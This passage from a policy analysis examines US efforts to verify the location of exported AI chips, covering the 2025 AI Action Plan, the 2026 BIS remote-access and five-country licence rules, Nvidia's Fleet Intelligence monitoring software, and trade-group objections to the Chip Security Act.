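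The plan's next recommendation partly addresses that problem. Commerce would lead a new effort with intelligence officials to find where diversion is happening. The government could use the results to expand end-use monitoring, which checks who has an exported product and how they are using it, with priority for high-risk countries where BIS has no export control officer. This recommendation was probably easier to act on than the first because it has one lead agency and describes work that BIS already does.

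Both items need staff. In comments CNAS (2025) published alongside the plan's text, Geoff Gertz called more investment in BIS enforcement "a great idea" and urged the administration to keep pressing Congress for a larger BIS budget. His colleague Caleb Withers agreed with the White House that creative solutions were worth pursuing and called location verification "underexplored".

### Selling more chips with fewer limits in advance

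The administration wanted to sell American AI technology to many more countries, and it had just given up the AI Diffusion Rule, the main tool it had inherited for controlling those sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) set out the rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration.

The rule would have created a tiered worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and new controls on the weights (the learned numerical values) of some AI models. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the main exceptions would have let eighteen allies and partners receive chips without a licence and allowed limited amounts of computing power to go to any country not under an arms embargo. A buyer elsewhere who wanted a large data centre would generally have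 needed some form of US authorisation.

Chip companies and partner governments protested. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, but it had not fully worked out the new system, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The old text remained in the regulations for another eighteen months, and companies were unsure which parts still applied.

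The Action Plan stated the administration's new priority, that the United States should export its "full AI technology stack", from chips to applications, to every country willing to join an American AI alliance. It called failure to meet foreign demand "an unforced error" that would send those countries to America's rivals. The Commerce Department was to collect proposals for export packages from groups of companies and help arrange deals. President Trump signed an executive order on promoting these exports when the plan came out, as Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) notes.

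Location verification suits this policy better than the Diffusion Rule did. A government worried about diversion can restrict sales beforehand, or allow them freely and check afterwards where the chips are. The second approach makes sense only if the checks work. But compulsory checks could deter the customers the export drive was meant to win. By committing only to "explore" verification, the administration could support the idea without taking that risk yet.

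The plan covers exports and location verification under separate headings and does not connect them. It says that the export packages must meet "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards", and the White House could easily have made a location check one of them. Buyers would then have accepted the check as part of a deal they wanted.

### "Software or physical changes"

On 5 August 2025, Michael Kratsios, the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy and one of the plan's architects, told Bloomberg Television that there was discussion of the "software or physical changes you could make to the chips themselves" to track their location better. He added that the plan had explicitly included this, according to Lee, Amin and Lun in *U.S. explores location trackers for AI chips, official says*.

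His remark shows that officials were considering hardware as well as software less than two weeks after the plan came out. Physical changes would take years to reach customers and be much harder to reverse than an optional program. They would also be more likely to alarm foreign buyers, and China had summoned Nvidia the week before over alleged security risks in its chips.

Kratsios also said that he had not "personally" discussed location tracking with Nvidia or AMD. Other officials may have done so, and only two weeks had passed. But his office was one of the three that were supposed to explore the technology with industry, and Nvidia and AMD were the two American companies whose chips mattered most.

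The interview's setting shows the tension in the policy. Kratsios was in South Korea for a meeting of Asia-Pacific ministers, where he urged their governments to build on American technology. The administration was preparing federal financing to help them pay for it.

### Hidden trackers in shipments

A week later, Reuters reported that US authorities were already tracking some chips by a much older method, secretly putting location devices in selected shipments that they thought were at high risk of diversion to China (*US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, carried by The Nation Thailand, 2025). Two people with direct knowledge described the tactic. Five others in the server trade said they knew of trackers in shipments of Dell and Super Micro servers containing Nvidia and AMD chips.

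In one 2024 case, a shipment of Dell servers had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones inside the packaging and the servers. Another source had seen images and videos of resellers removing trackers, some of them about the size of a smartphone. BIS is typically involved in such operations, and Homeland Security Investigations and the FBI may take part. American investigators have used trackers for decades on other controlled goods, such as aircraft parts. Reuters could not establish how often they had used them on chips, or when they began.

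Secretly tracking shipments resembles location verification only in its aim. An investigator hides a device in a suspicious shipment and relies on nobody noticing it. The device is separate from the chip, so a tracker in the packaging no longer shows where the servers are once a reseller unpacks them. A timing check identifies the chip itself and can cover every chip whose owner cooperates.

The trackers have the advantage of secrecy. A smuggler who knows about a timing check can keep the chip offline, but he has to find a hidden tracker before he can defeat it. The trackers are also useful in building criminal cases because they can record a shipment's route, which helps to show who moved it. However, the resellers' videos suggest that at least some people in the trade had learned to look for trackers.

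The public could easily confuse the two methods. Nvidia responded to the report by saying it does not install secret tracking devices in its products. Dell said it was not aware of a government initiative to put trackers in its shipments. Both statements are compatible with the Reuters account because the sources did not know who had installed the devices or where along the route.

### What Commerce did next

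The Action Plan did not require the agencies to publish anything about their exploration, so outsiders must judge it mainly from the rules that followed. In March 2026, eight months after the plan, the Chip Security Act's lead sponsors were still asking Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to start implementing parts of their bill.

BIS had an obvious occasion to attach technical conditions to chip sales in January 2026, when it began to consider licences for H200-class chips bound for China case by case. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* summarises the conditions as certification that American customers have enough supply, testing by an independent US laboratory, and safeguards on customers and remote users. Under the text in the Federal Register (2026), shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company ships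 for use in the United States, the laboratory must confirm the chips' technical capabilities before every shipment, and the applicant must list remote users in certain countries.

None of these conditions is a location check, and there is a good reason BIS might not have wanted one. A ping that rules out China is of no use for a chip licensed to be there. The concern after such a sale is that the chip will reach a military user, and a method accurate to a few hundred kilometres cannot distinguish a military laboratory from a commercial one in the same city.

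BIS's guidance of 31 May 2026 concerned where a buyer is headquartered, which is another question that a chip's location cannot settle. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* explains that the retreat from the Diffusion Rule had made it unclear whether a 2023 licence requirement still applied in full to Chinese companies' operations in other countries. BIS confirmed a year later that it did.

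### The November 2026 rule

On 16 November 2026, BIS released its largest change to the chip controls since the Diffusion Rule, and it took effect three days later. According to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), BIS said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had ordered and written the rule. The council was one of the three bodies the Action Plan had asked to explore location verification.

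The first main part covers remote access, meaning the use of a chip over the internet by someone in another country. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* traces the gap this part closes to a 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that export controls did not apply to providing computing power through the cloud. BIS repeated that position in 2014. A Chinese company that could not import advanced chips could therefore legally rent them in Malaysia.

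The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre, wherever it is, if the exporter knows that the centre will supply a "significant" amount of computing power to certain companies. The requirement applies if the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS reviews applications case by case. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

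"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. This is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores roughly 15,800, and the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work across them.

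The requirement also applies when a data centre takes on such customers after the original export. Centres that already serve them above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

Location verification would be almost useless for enforcing this part. A rented chip stays where it is, so it would pass every timing check even while a company in Beijing used it. Interconnect's *Five Interesting Things about the White House AI Action Plan* had welcomed the plan's interest in location features but pointed out that it contained no restriction on cloud services.

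The second main part requires a licence for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and any other country the Commerce Secretary adds. This requirement is much closer to the problem that location verification is meant to solve. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if someone files the required reports, which Stan describes as monthly. The exemption resembles an option in the August 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act that would let a US company certify that it still had all its chips.

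The rule does not appear to require proof of location. BIS's summary lists licences, reports and "robust due diligence" on customers, including their indirect owners, but no technical check of where chips are. Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes doesn't include one either. BIS could still make location verification a condition of individual licences, or accept its results as evidence that an exporter's earlier chips had stayed in place.

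Without such a check, the five-country requirement mostly moves scrutiny back to the time of sale, when a convincing front company may still get a licence. Smugglers can also route chips through a country outside the five, such as India. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* recounts a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

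To discourage governments from tolerating evasion, Commerce said it might respond with import restrictions, further licence rules or a lower status in the export control system. John Moolenaar welcomed the rule as "an important step" in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

### Whether exploring first was the right order

The argument for exploring first is that, as of July 2025, nobody had shown how well location checks would work on hundreds of thousands of chips in ordinary data centres. A mandate might have committed companies to a poor method while the government was asking other countries to buy more American hardware. Export Compliance Daily reported that some technology policy experts expected a mandate to be hard to implement and likely to push trading partners towards chips without location features. Exploration cost customers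 nothing and left Nvidia free to develop optional software.

The checks might also produce data that officials could not interpret. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage and a Risk* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which might be running cloud services for an American company or belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. This is a good example, but it is more an argument against relying on location alone than against checking it. The article mainly criticizes real-time tracking, and a periodic check that a chip is outside China would need much less infrastructure.

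*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), provides the best support for moving in stages. It concludes that location verification would help enforcement by generating leads and raising smugglers' costs, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". It also warns that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. If policymakers go ahead, CSET recommends that they first let each responsible company choose its own form of verification. After a testing period, BIS could mandate the methods that had worked best or continue to let companies choose.

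CSET's sequence differs from what the administration did because its first stage is already a requirement. Regulators would require companies to use a verification method but let them choose which one. The House committee's version of the Chip Security Act is closer to this sequence than the Action Plan.

Supporters of a mandate mostly implied that exploration delayed action. Few of them attacked the plan, and Representative Huizenga even presented his bill as a way to carry it out. But they described a problem that was already serious. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers that BIS had "no reliable way" to know where chips ended up after export. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reported that BIS's very limited resources had made a crackdown on smuggling almost impossible. If they were right, each month of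 exploration allowed more chips to be exported without a required location check.

Voluntary exploration also gives sellers a reason not to check where their chips are, because much of a company's liability under the export rules depends on what it knows. A seller that checks may discover missing chips and would then have to act on the discovery. A competitor that doesn't check runs less legal risk, though it still can't ignore obvious warning signs. A requirement that applied to everyone would remove most of the disadvantage of checking.

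The harm from the delay depends on how many smugglers a check would have caught, which is uncertain. Testing before choosing a method still seems sensible, because little was known about how well the methods would work at scale. The weaker part of the policy was that it set no date or public test for ending the exploration. Fourteen months after the plan, CSET was still recommending a testing period.

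The November rule gives BIS a way to run one without waiting for Congress. The agency could ask some licence applicants in Malaysia or Thailand to verify the location of their chips, send inspectors to a sample of the same sites, and compare the results.

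## Nvidia's offer of voluntary software

Throughout 2025, Nvidia maintained that customers could choose to install monitoring software, but that its chips should have no built-in tracking, backdoor or kill switch. The White House's decision to explore location verification without requiring it left the company free to take that approach. Nvidia released its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, in May 2026. In November it said it would require the service of neoclouds outside the United States. (Neoclouds are newer cloud companies whose main business is renting out AI chips.)

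### The case against built-in controls

In early August 2025, Nvidia published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a post by its chief security officer, David Reber Jr. Reber was writing for American politicians, who were considering new requirements for chips, and Chinese regulators, who had summoned Nvidia the week before over suspected hidden controls. The post appeared in English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*.

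Reber objected mainly that a kill switch creates a single point of failure. A chip with a kill switch needs a way to verify shutdown commands, and anyone who steals or fakes the authorisation can shut chips down too. Nvidia's GPUs run in CT scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars as well as AI data centres, so an attacker could disrupt much more than language model training. Reber called such controls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He contrasted them with "defense in depth", the practice of layering safeguards so that no single flaw can bring down a system.

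When researchers discovered Spectre and Meltdown, two serious flaws in computer processors, governments and industry worked together to remove the danger. A law requiring a kill switch, he argued, would make companies add a vulnerability on purpose. He also cited the Clipper chip, the US government's backdoored encryption device of 1993. Researchers found flaws in it, and users trusted it less simply because the government had access.

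Reber accepted some monitoring, writing that Nvidia had always supported diagnostics, performance monitoring and bug reporting "with the user's knowledge and consent". Some people had suggested the "find my phone" and "remote wipe" features on smartphones as models for a GPU kill switch. Reber answered that those features are optional software the user controls, while a hardware kill switch would be like a car whose dealer kept a remote control for the parking brake.

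These are good arguments against kill switches, but they apply much less to location verification, which the post never mentions. Having a chip sign a random number for a landmark server doesn't let anyone turn the chip off. An attacker who subverted the check might learn roughly where the chip was, or make it seem to be somewhere else, but the CT scanner would keep working. The Clipper chip is also an awkward example, because the CNAS researchers had cited it as a warning in the same paper that recommended location verification.

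Export Compliance Daily (2025) pointed out that the Chip Security Act would require location verification but not kill switches. Reber's concern still had some basis, because the original bill's study of further mechanisms could have led to a kill switch.

The phone comparison has another weakness, which Reber didn't discuss. People turn on "find my phone" because they want their phones back, but a smuggler has no such reason to install software that reports where his chips are. Requiring the owner's consent makes monitoring more acceptable to honest customers but also lets smugglers refuse it.

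### Two accounts in one week

Four months later, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built the kind of software Reber had said it could support. Outlets including TRT World carried the story on 10 December 2025 (*Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, 2025). In The Standard's version, people familiar with the matter said Nvidia had privately demonstrated a feature that could indicate which country a chip was in. They described it as an optional software update that used the GPUs' confidential computing features.

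An unnamed Nvidia official told Reuters that the software was for tracking the computing performance of a customer's chips, and that it would use the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers to estimate their location about as well as other internet services can. The official said Blackwell chips would get it first because they have more security features for attestation than the earlier Hopper and Ampere generations. Nvidia was examining options for those older chips.

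Nvidia's statement to Reuters was much narrower. It described a customer-installed program that uses telemetry (operating data that a machine reports, such as temperature and errors) to monitor the "health, integrity and inventory" of GPUs. An inventory might well include locations, but Nvidia didn't mention them in the statement.

Nvidia's own post that week was almost entirely about data centre operations. The software would help customers find overheating machines, spot failing parts and stay within energy budgets. Customers would be able to view their GPUs worldwide or by "compute zones", which Nvidia defined as "groups of nodes [servers] enrolled in the same physical or cloud locations". Nvidia did not mention export controls, smuggling or reply times in the post, and said that its GPUs have no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors".

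That denial is consistent with what Reuters described. A server can time an ordinary chip's reply using functions the chip already has, so Nvidia could offer a location check without adding tracking hardware.

In a further statement obtained by CNBC and republished by Vietnam Star, Nvidia said there was no kill switch and no feature for controlling the machines remotely, only "read-only telemetry sent to NVIDIA". CNBC also noticed that a screenshot in Nvidia's post showed a machine's IP address and location. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, noted that the post didn't explain where the location came from. It might have come from the customer, network data, a cloud provider or another source.

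By the end of the week, Nvidia had publicly confirmed that it was building optional monitoring software, that the software would send data to Nvidia, and that the dashboard would group machines by location. Reuters attributed the private demonstrations, the use of reply times and the priority for Blackwell only to unnamed sources, though one of them worked for Nvidia. Wccftech blurred this distinction, reporting that Nvidia had confirmed the new service in an official statement and presenting location verification as part of it. Tom's Hardware noted that the company had not formally confirmed that the software could determine a chip's location.

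Briefly's *Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location*, a collection of news from other outlets, quoted a slightly different description of the method, in which the software would compare a chip's response time with an expected value in a lookup table. This differs slightly from the distance calculation that Brass and Aarne proposed. A table of expected times could account for the slow or indirect routes that make the distance circle so wide, but it would need updating whenever a network changed its routes, and a surprising result would not have the same physical guarantee.

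### How the software works

Nvidia first offered the product to selected customers as GPU Health. On its page for that version, Nvidia promised an inventory of chips and cryptographic checks of their integrity but didn't mention location verification. The company renamed it Fleet Intelligence and made it generally available in May 2026, free to owners, operators and cloud tenants of its data-centre GPUs. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026), published on 13 May, named Lambda and IREN, two companies that rent out GPUs, as early customers.

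Nvidia's documentation describes the following process:

1. The customer applies for access, and Nvidia reviews the application, according to Nvidia's *Signing Up for Fleet Intelligence*.
2. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server that contains GPUs. An enrolment token, which works like a temporary password, connects the server to the customer's account.
3. The agent reads data such as power use, temperature, memory use, errors and software versions, and sends them to Nvidia's cloud service.
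4. On the newer chips, the agent also asks each GPU for signed measurements of its firmware. An Nvidia service compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. This happens daily, or whenever the customer asks.
5. The customer views the results on a dashboard in NGC, Nvidia's cloud portal, and can download reports.

According to Nvidia's project page, the agent uses less than 100 megabytes of memory and under 1% of a processor's time. It only reads data and does not change the machine's settings.

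Customers also have a good deal of control over the software. Nvidia's *Architecture* guide lists sending data to a remote service as optional, and the agent can write its results to local files instead. That could suit a data centre with no outside connection, though Nvidia would then receive no data unless the customer passed the files on. According to Nvidia's configuration instructions, customers can also choose which components report, and a setting that matches none of them effectively disables them all.

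Nvidia kept its December promise to publish the agent's code. It had an early version online by 3 March (Nvidia, 2026), under a licence that lets anyone read, change and reuse the code, and had reached version 1.2.1 by 28 April (Nvidia, 2026). A customer worried about spying can therefore check what data the agent sends from its servers, or have the agent write out a sample. But the published code doesn't cover Nvidia's cloud service, so an outsider can establish what data Nvidia receives but not everything Nvidia might work out from them.

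The main limit at launch was that attestation worked only on newer chips. Nvidia's launch post said Fleet Intelligence could monitor the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but offered attestation only on the latter two. Hopper includes the H100 and H200. The H100 can attest to its identity, but Fleet Intelligence did not use that ability. A later update added the still older Ampere chips and the related Ada Lovelace generation, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes.

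Attestation matters for export enforcement because without it, the service relies on what the server's software reports. Nvidia receives cryptographic evidence that a response came from a particular genuine GPU if the chip is a Blackwell, but for an H100 it gets a serial number from a program on a machine that the customer controls.

### What the location record contains

Fleet Intelligence holds two kinds of information about location. The first is the compute zone. Customers originally created these zones on the dashboard, and Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* suggested grouping machines by data centre, state or country. The release notes say that the agent now assigns zones automatically, but Nvidia's *Inventory* guide explains that customers must supply the zone's name when they install the agent. A compute zone is therefore still the customer's own statement about where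 a machine is, and a company in Shenzhen could presumably enter "Singapore".

The second kind appears in the inventory report. Nvidia's *Get inventory report*, a technical reference for programmers, lists fields for each server's city, region, country, latitude and longitude. The same entry can hold the server's public internet address, GPU serial numbers, enrollment date and last integrity check result. This is close to the registry of chips and locations that Brass and Aarne wanted officials to have, except that Nvidia holds it and customers supply the data.

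The reference doesn't explain how the service obtains the coordinates. If they came from the public internet address, a customer could easily fake them, and timing would be much better evidence. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reported in December 2026 that the system uses communication delays as well as telemetry, which supports the Reuters account of a year earlier. The attestation result also includes a check that the GPU signed the right random number, which is one of the main parts of a timing check. However, neither the launch post nor the release notes describe a timing method.

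The coordinates could also look more precise than they are. Nvidia's sample entry places a server in Baltimore and gives its latitude and longitude to four decimal places, a precision of about 11 metres. CSET puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The entry has no field for the margin of error or the method used, so an official reading it could not tell a timed measurement from a guess based on an internet address.

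Several updates made the reports more useful as evidence. Version 1.3 fixed a bug that gave some GB200 chips duplicate serial numbers, which would be a serious fault in a record meant to account for every chip. Version 1.5 added a digitally signed inventory report. The signature shows that Nvidia's service produced the report and that nobody has edited it since, so a customer can't delete a line without detection before sending it to a regulator. It doesn't show that the service received accurate data.

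Version 1.7 let customers have the system automatically remove machines that had been offline for a set period, but kept those machines in the inventory reports. This is sensible for investigators, since a server that stops reporting may have moved. However, the version 1.1 guide gives a default retention period of 365 days, which the customer can change. US export rules generally require companies to keep records for five years, so a customer relying on Fleet Intelligence to show compliance would probably need to save its own copies.

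### Who can see the location and act on it

The customer can see its whole inventory. Cloud companies and the tenants who rent their machines both have access to the service, with separate rules for each group's alerts. Nvidia also receives the data. Its December 2025 post called the telemetry "customer managed", which is true of what the agent collects, but Nvidia hosts the dashboard and its underlying records in its own cloud.

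In all of Nvidia's descriptions, the US government has no direct view of the dashboard. It can get the information through the customer or Nvidia, and Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* that the records feed audits by BIS. When Nvidia announced the software, Olejnik predicted that companies affected by export controls could use it to prove to regulators that their GPUs were still in approved places.

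He also thought it could reveal patterns of use that differed from what a customer had declared. This might be the more valuable information under BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access, which location data can do little to enforce. If a data centre said it ran small jobs for local businesses, but thousands of its GPUs worked together at full power for weeks, it would look more like it was training a large model. The telemetry wouldn't identify the user, but it would give BIS a reason to ask. The same data could worry an honest customer who regards the size and timing of its training runs as a trade secret.

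The software might show Nvidia that its chips are in a forbidden region, but Nvidia would have no technical means of switching them off, according to TechSpot. The company could still question the customer, send someone to the site, refuse further orders or tell BIS.

Receiving the data also gives Nvidia a strong legal reason to act on clear evidence, because once its own servers have recorded a chip in China, it will find it much harder to claim it didn't know.

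### From an option to a condition of sale

The first move towards a requirement came in Southeast Asia. *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, published by Tom's Hardware on 6 November 2026, cited a Bloomberg report that computing providers there had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. A provider could still decline, but it would not qualify for that status.

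On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence "to help combat the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion". Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reported that the company now described the tool as a secure way to verify the location and identity of products for US export compliance. Six months earlier, Nvidia's launch post had presented it as a way to keep GPUs healthy and busy, and had not mentioned export controls.

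The requirement was one part of a larger compliance programme. Nvidia said it would apply BIS's new remote access rules worldwide, and it urged Congress to make them law. It also created a chief compliance officer position that will report to both the board and the chief executive, Jensen Huang. It will continue to inspect customers' sites after shipment, where inspectors can look for machines that never send any data.

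Political pressure probably explains much of the announcement's timing. It came the day before Huang was due to face Congress, where members wanted to know how Nvidia's most advanced chips had reached China. BIS had issued its five-country licence requirement two weeks earlier, and the Chip Security Act was under negotiation for the defence bill. Stanciuc cites Bloomberg, which judged the programme a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

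Nvidia kept to part of its 2025 position, since Fleet Intelligence is still software that the customer installs, with no kill switch and no new hardware. But Reber's case for such software also rested on its being optional and under the user's control. A neocloud that must run the agent in order to buy chips can refuse only by buying something else. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, according to Voltgrid News. The requirement's effect depends largely on whether customers may still turn off individual components or keep their data in local files, which remains unclear.

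Nvidia said that Fleet Intelligence already monitored more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, which shows that the software works in real data centres, at least for customers who want it to. But that is a small part of the hardware in use. According to its launch post, Nvidia runs hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its DGX Cloud service alone. The total doesn't show how many of the monitored chips are outside the United States, or how many are new enough for attestation.

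### Customers' reactions and the buyers left out

Early users liked the software for reasons unrelated to smuggling. Chuan Li, Lambda's chief scientific officer, said in Nvidia's launch post that it had given his research team a full view of their Blackwell and Hopper chips and caught early signs of failure. Tom's Hardware had pointed out in December 2025 that an opt-in tool might do little to stop smugglers. The monitoring features are Nvidia's best answer to the narrower problem of getting honest customers to install the software, since they help operators even if no regulator ever asks for a report.

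Companies doing business in Southeast Asia had more mixed feelings about the new measures. Richard Rudometkin is a vice-president of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that supplies Nvidia hardware and has set up a hub in Malaysia. He told Martin that BIS's new rules were "another hurdle" for customers who had already passed background checks, and he worried about "vilifying an entire region". But he said his company would "by all means" use Fleet Intelligence if a promise to install it helped customers get approval for GPUs.

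His answer is some evidence for the bargain that the Chip Security Act's sponsors have described, in which sellers accept location checks in return for easier access to foreign markets. But this is only one seller's view, and his support depended on faster licence approval, which Nvidia can't promise even if it requires the tool, because BIS makes that decision.

The requirement also affects the neoclouds' customers. In Germany, *Nvidia will KI-Cloud-Anbieter außerhalb der USA zur Standortprüfung seiner Chips verpflichten* (Seyfferth, 2026) advised companies that rent GPUs on what data the service collects and what they should clarify. A tenant that chose a European provider to keep information about its work away from American companies would now have telemetry about its rented machines going to Nvidia.

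Many buyers remain outside the requirement:

- American neoclouds are exempt. If "non-US" refers to where a company is based, as it seems to, an American neocloud could run a data centre in Malaysia without the tool.
- The largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are not neoclouds in the usual sense.
- Banks, universities, manufacturers and government bodies that buy chips for their own use don't rent them out.
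- Shell companies that buy through a reseller may have no direct dealings with Nvidia at all.

There is a reasonable case for starting with foreign neoclouds. They buy many chips, and Nvidia knows less about them than about Microsoft. They also keep needing new chips, so the threat of losing access to Nvidia's products should matter to them. But the 8,000 chips that reportedly reached Russia went through an Indian pharmaceutical company, which a rule limited to neoclouds would not have covered. If such a rule makes neoclouds harder to use as a front, some smugglers will choose another kind of business.

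Because the requirement is Nvidia's own, the company decides which customers count as neoclouds, what exceptions to allow and how long to keep the rule, and it loses sales if it is strict. The House committee's version of the Chip Security Act would instead bind every company that exports the covered chips. Nvidia can act faster than Congress and can easily change its programme as the technology changes. Supporters of a mandate can cite the programme as evidence that such checks are practical, and opponents can cite it as evidence that industry will introduce them without a law.

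### Comparable steps by other companies

Other companies have built some of the components that a location check needs. Intel's Trust Authority service can attest Nvidia's GPUs as well as Intel's own hardware. According to Intel's documentation, a customer can run the verification on its own premises, but the verifier still needs reference values and certificate information from Nvidia. The service establishes that a chip is genuine and unaltered, but not where it is. Still, it shows that a company other than Nvidia can check the identity of an Nvidia chip. Somebody else could in principle operate the landmark servers too, which might reassure customers who don't want to report to the company that sold them the hardware.

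Converge Digest reports that AMD and Intel are also building telemetry and reliability software for large groups of AI chips, and that these tools are beginning to compete with Nvidia's. Such software can be a starting point for location verification, as Fleet Intelligence was, because a program that reports a chip's temperature can also send the chip's signed replies to a landmark server.

Server makers such as Dell and Super Micro often know the first buyer when Nvidia doesn't. They could install a software agent before shipment and record which GPU went into which server. That record would help an investigator notice if someone had moved a GPU to another server.

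Engineers have also begun to consider a common method that would not depend on one manufacturer. *V-GAP* (2026) is a March draft hosted by the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. It describes how a server could use hardware-protected keys to prove where a piece of software is running. The location estimate could combine several sources of data and would include an indication of its quality, which Nvidia's inventory entry lacks. The draft also provides for a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that would let a server prove it was inside an approved zone without revealing its exact position. This addresses a problem for Fleet Intelligence customers, who currently have to show Nvidia much more than whether their chips are in a permitted country. However, anyone can submit such a draft, and most never become standards.

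## The case against a mandate from trade groups and cybersecurity specialists

The trade associations that represent Nvidia and its competitors opposed a legal requirement for location checks. Their best-known objection is the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act*, published on 3 March 2026, three weeks before the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted on the bill. In it, the association's chief executive, John Neuffer, rejected "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". He argued that rushing to require complex and costly features could damage trust in American chips and hurt the administration's export drive.

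David Isaacs (2025), a vice-president of the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), told a Senate committee that the group represents 99% of US chip companies by revenue and nearly two-thirds of foreign chip firms. Its members include Nvidia and AMD, according to NBC News. Two other opponents of a mandate, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) and TechNet, represent technology companies more broadly. ITI's 80 members include chip designers as well as the AI labs and cloud companies that buy the chips.

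The chipmakers themselves were more careful. CSIS observed in 2025 that Nvidia, AMD and Intel had neither openly opposed the bill nor endorsed it.

### Readiness and deadlines

The associations' first complaint is that a mandate would reverse the normal order, in which engineers test a security feature and agree on a standard before it becomes compulsory. TechNet calls this order "standards before statutes". CSIS similarly recommended an independent feasibility review led by NIST, the federal standards body, partly so that Congress would not have to rely on assurances from start-ups with a product to sell.

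In a joint letter, technology and semiconductor associations wanted proof that location verification worked "at a global deployment scale" before the law required it. *The Chip Security Act*, a point-by-point reply to the bill's critics from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, calls this a Catch-22, because companies that decline to deploy the technology can cite the lack of deployment as a reason to wait. It also quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop".

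Representative Bill Foster's account of his talks with Nvidia is more damaging to the SIA's position. He said the company's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review interview. The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the account.

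If Foster is right, "potentially infeasible" was a poor description of what the SIA's most important member believed. "Untested" was fairer, because a check that works in a demonstration could still produce thousands of false alarms across a million chips. One likely cause, according to CSIS, is that the largest cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so a chip that doesn't respond may just be idle. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence has since provided some experience at scale. Nvidia says it monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, but that figure doesn't show how often the recorded locations are correct.

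Critics also objected to the original 180-day deadline. CSIS estimates that major changes to a chip's design and manufacture take two to three years, but the first stage would have relied on software rather than on such changes.

The sponsors later allowed more time. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a version offered for the House defence bill in June, gave Commerce 210 days to report on suitable mechanisms, 270 days to propose rules and a year to finish them. It also specified that Commerce need not require any physical change to hardware. But companies would have to comply by the same one-year deadline. If Commerce used all its time, they would have 95 days between seeing the proposed rules and having to comply, and might not know the final terms until the day they applied. A company that had to install software in thousands of customers' servers could reasonably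 object to that schedule.

### Cost and liability

The published figures do not support the claim that a software check would be expensive to build. Even CSIS's highest estimate for running the landmark servers is a small fraction of the cost of designing one chip, and the SIA called the features "costly" without giving a figure. CSIS reported that the industry's main concern was strategic risk in foreign markets rather than technical cost.

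Nobody seems to have properly estimated the other costs. The audits, incident planning and compliance work that CSIS lists would recur with every product and might well cost more than the servers.

The Congressional Budget Office found that the bill's private-sector mandate would cost less than $214 million a year, but that figure does not include the cost of location checks. Exporters of these chips already need licences, and the law does not presume that they will get them, so the office did not count a new licence condition, including a location check, as a mandate. The mandate it considered was a duty on companies without licences to give Commerce information on request. The office also expected the bill to lead to more licence refusals, which fits poorly with the sponsors' promise of easier exports, though it did not say how many more.

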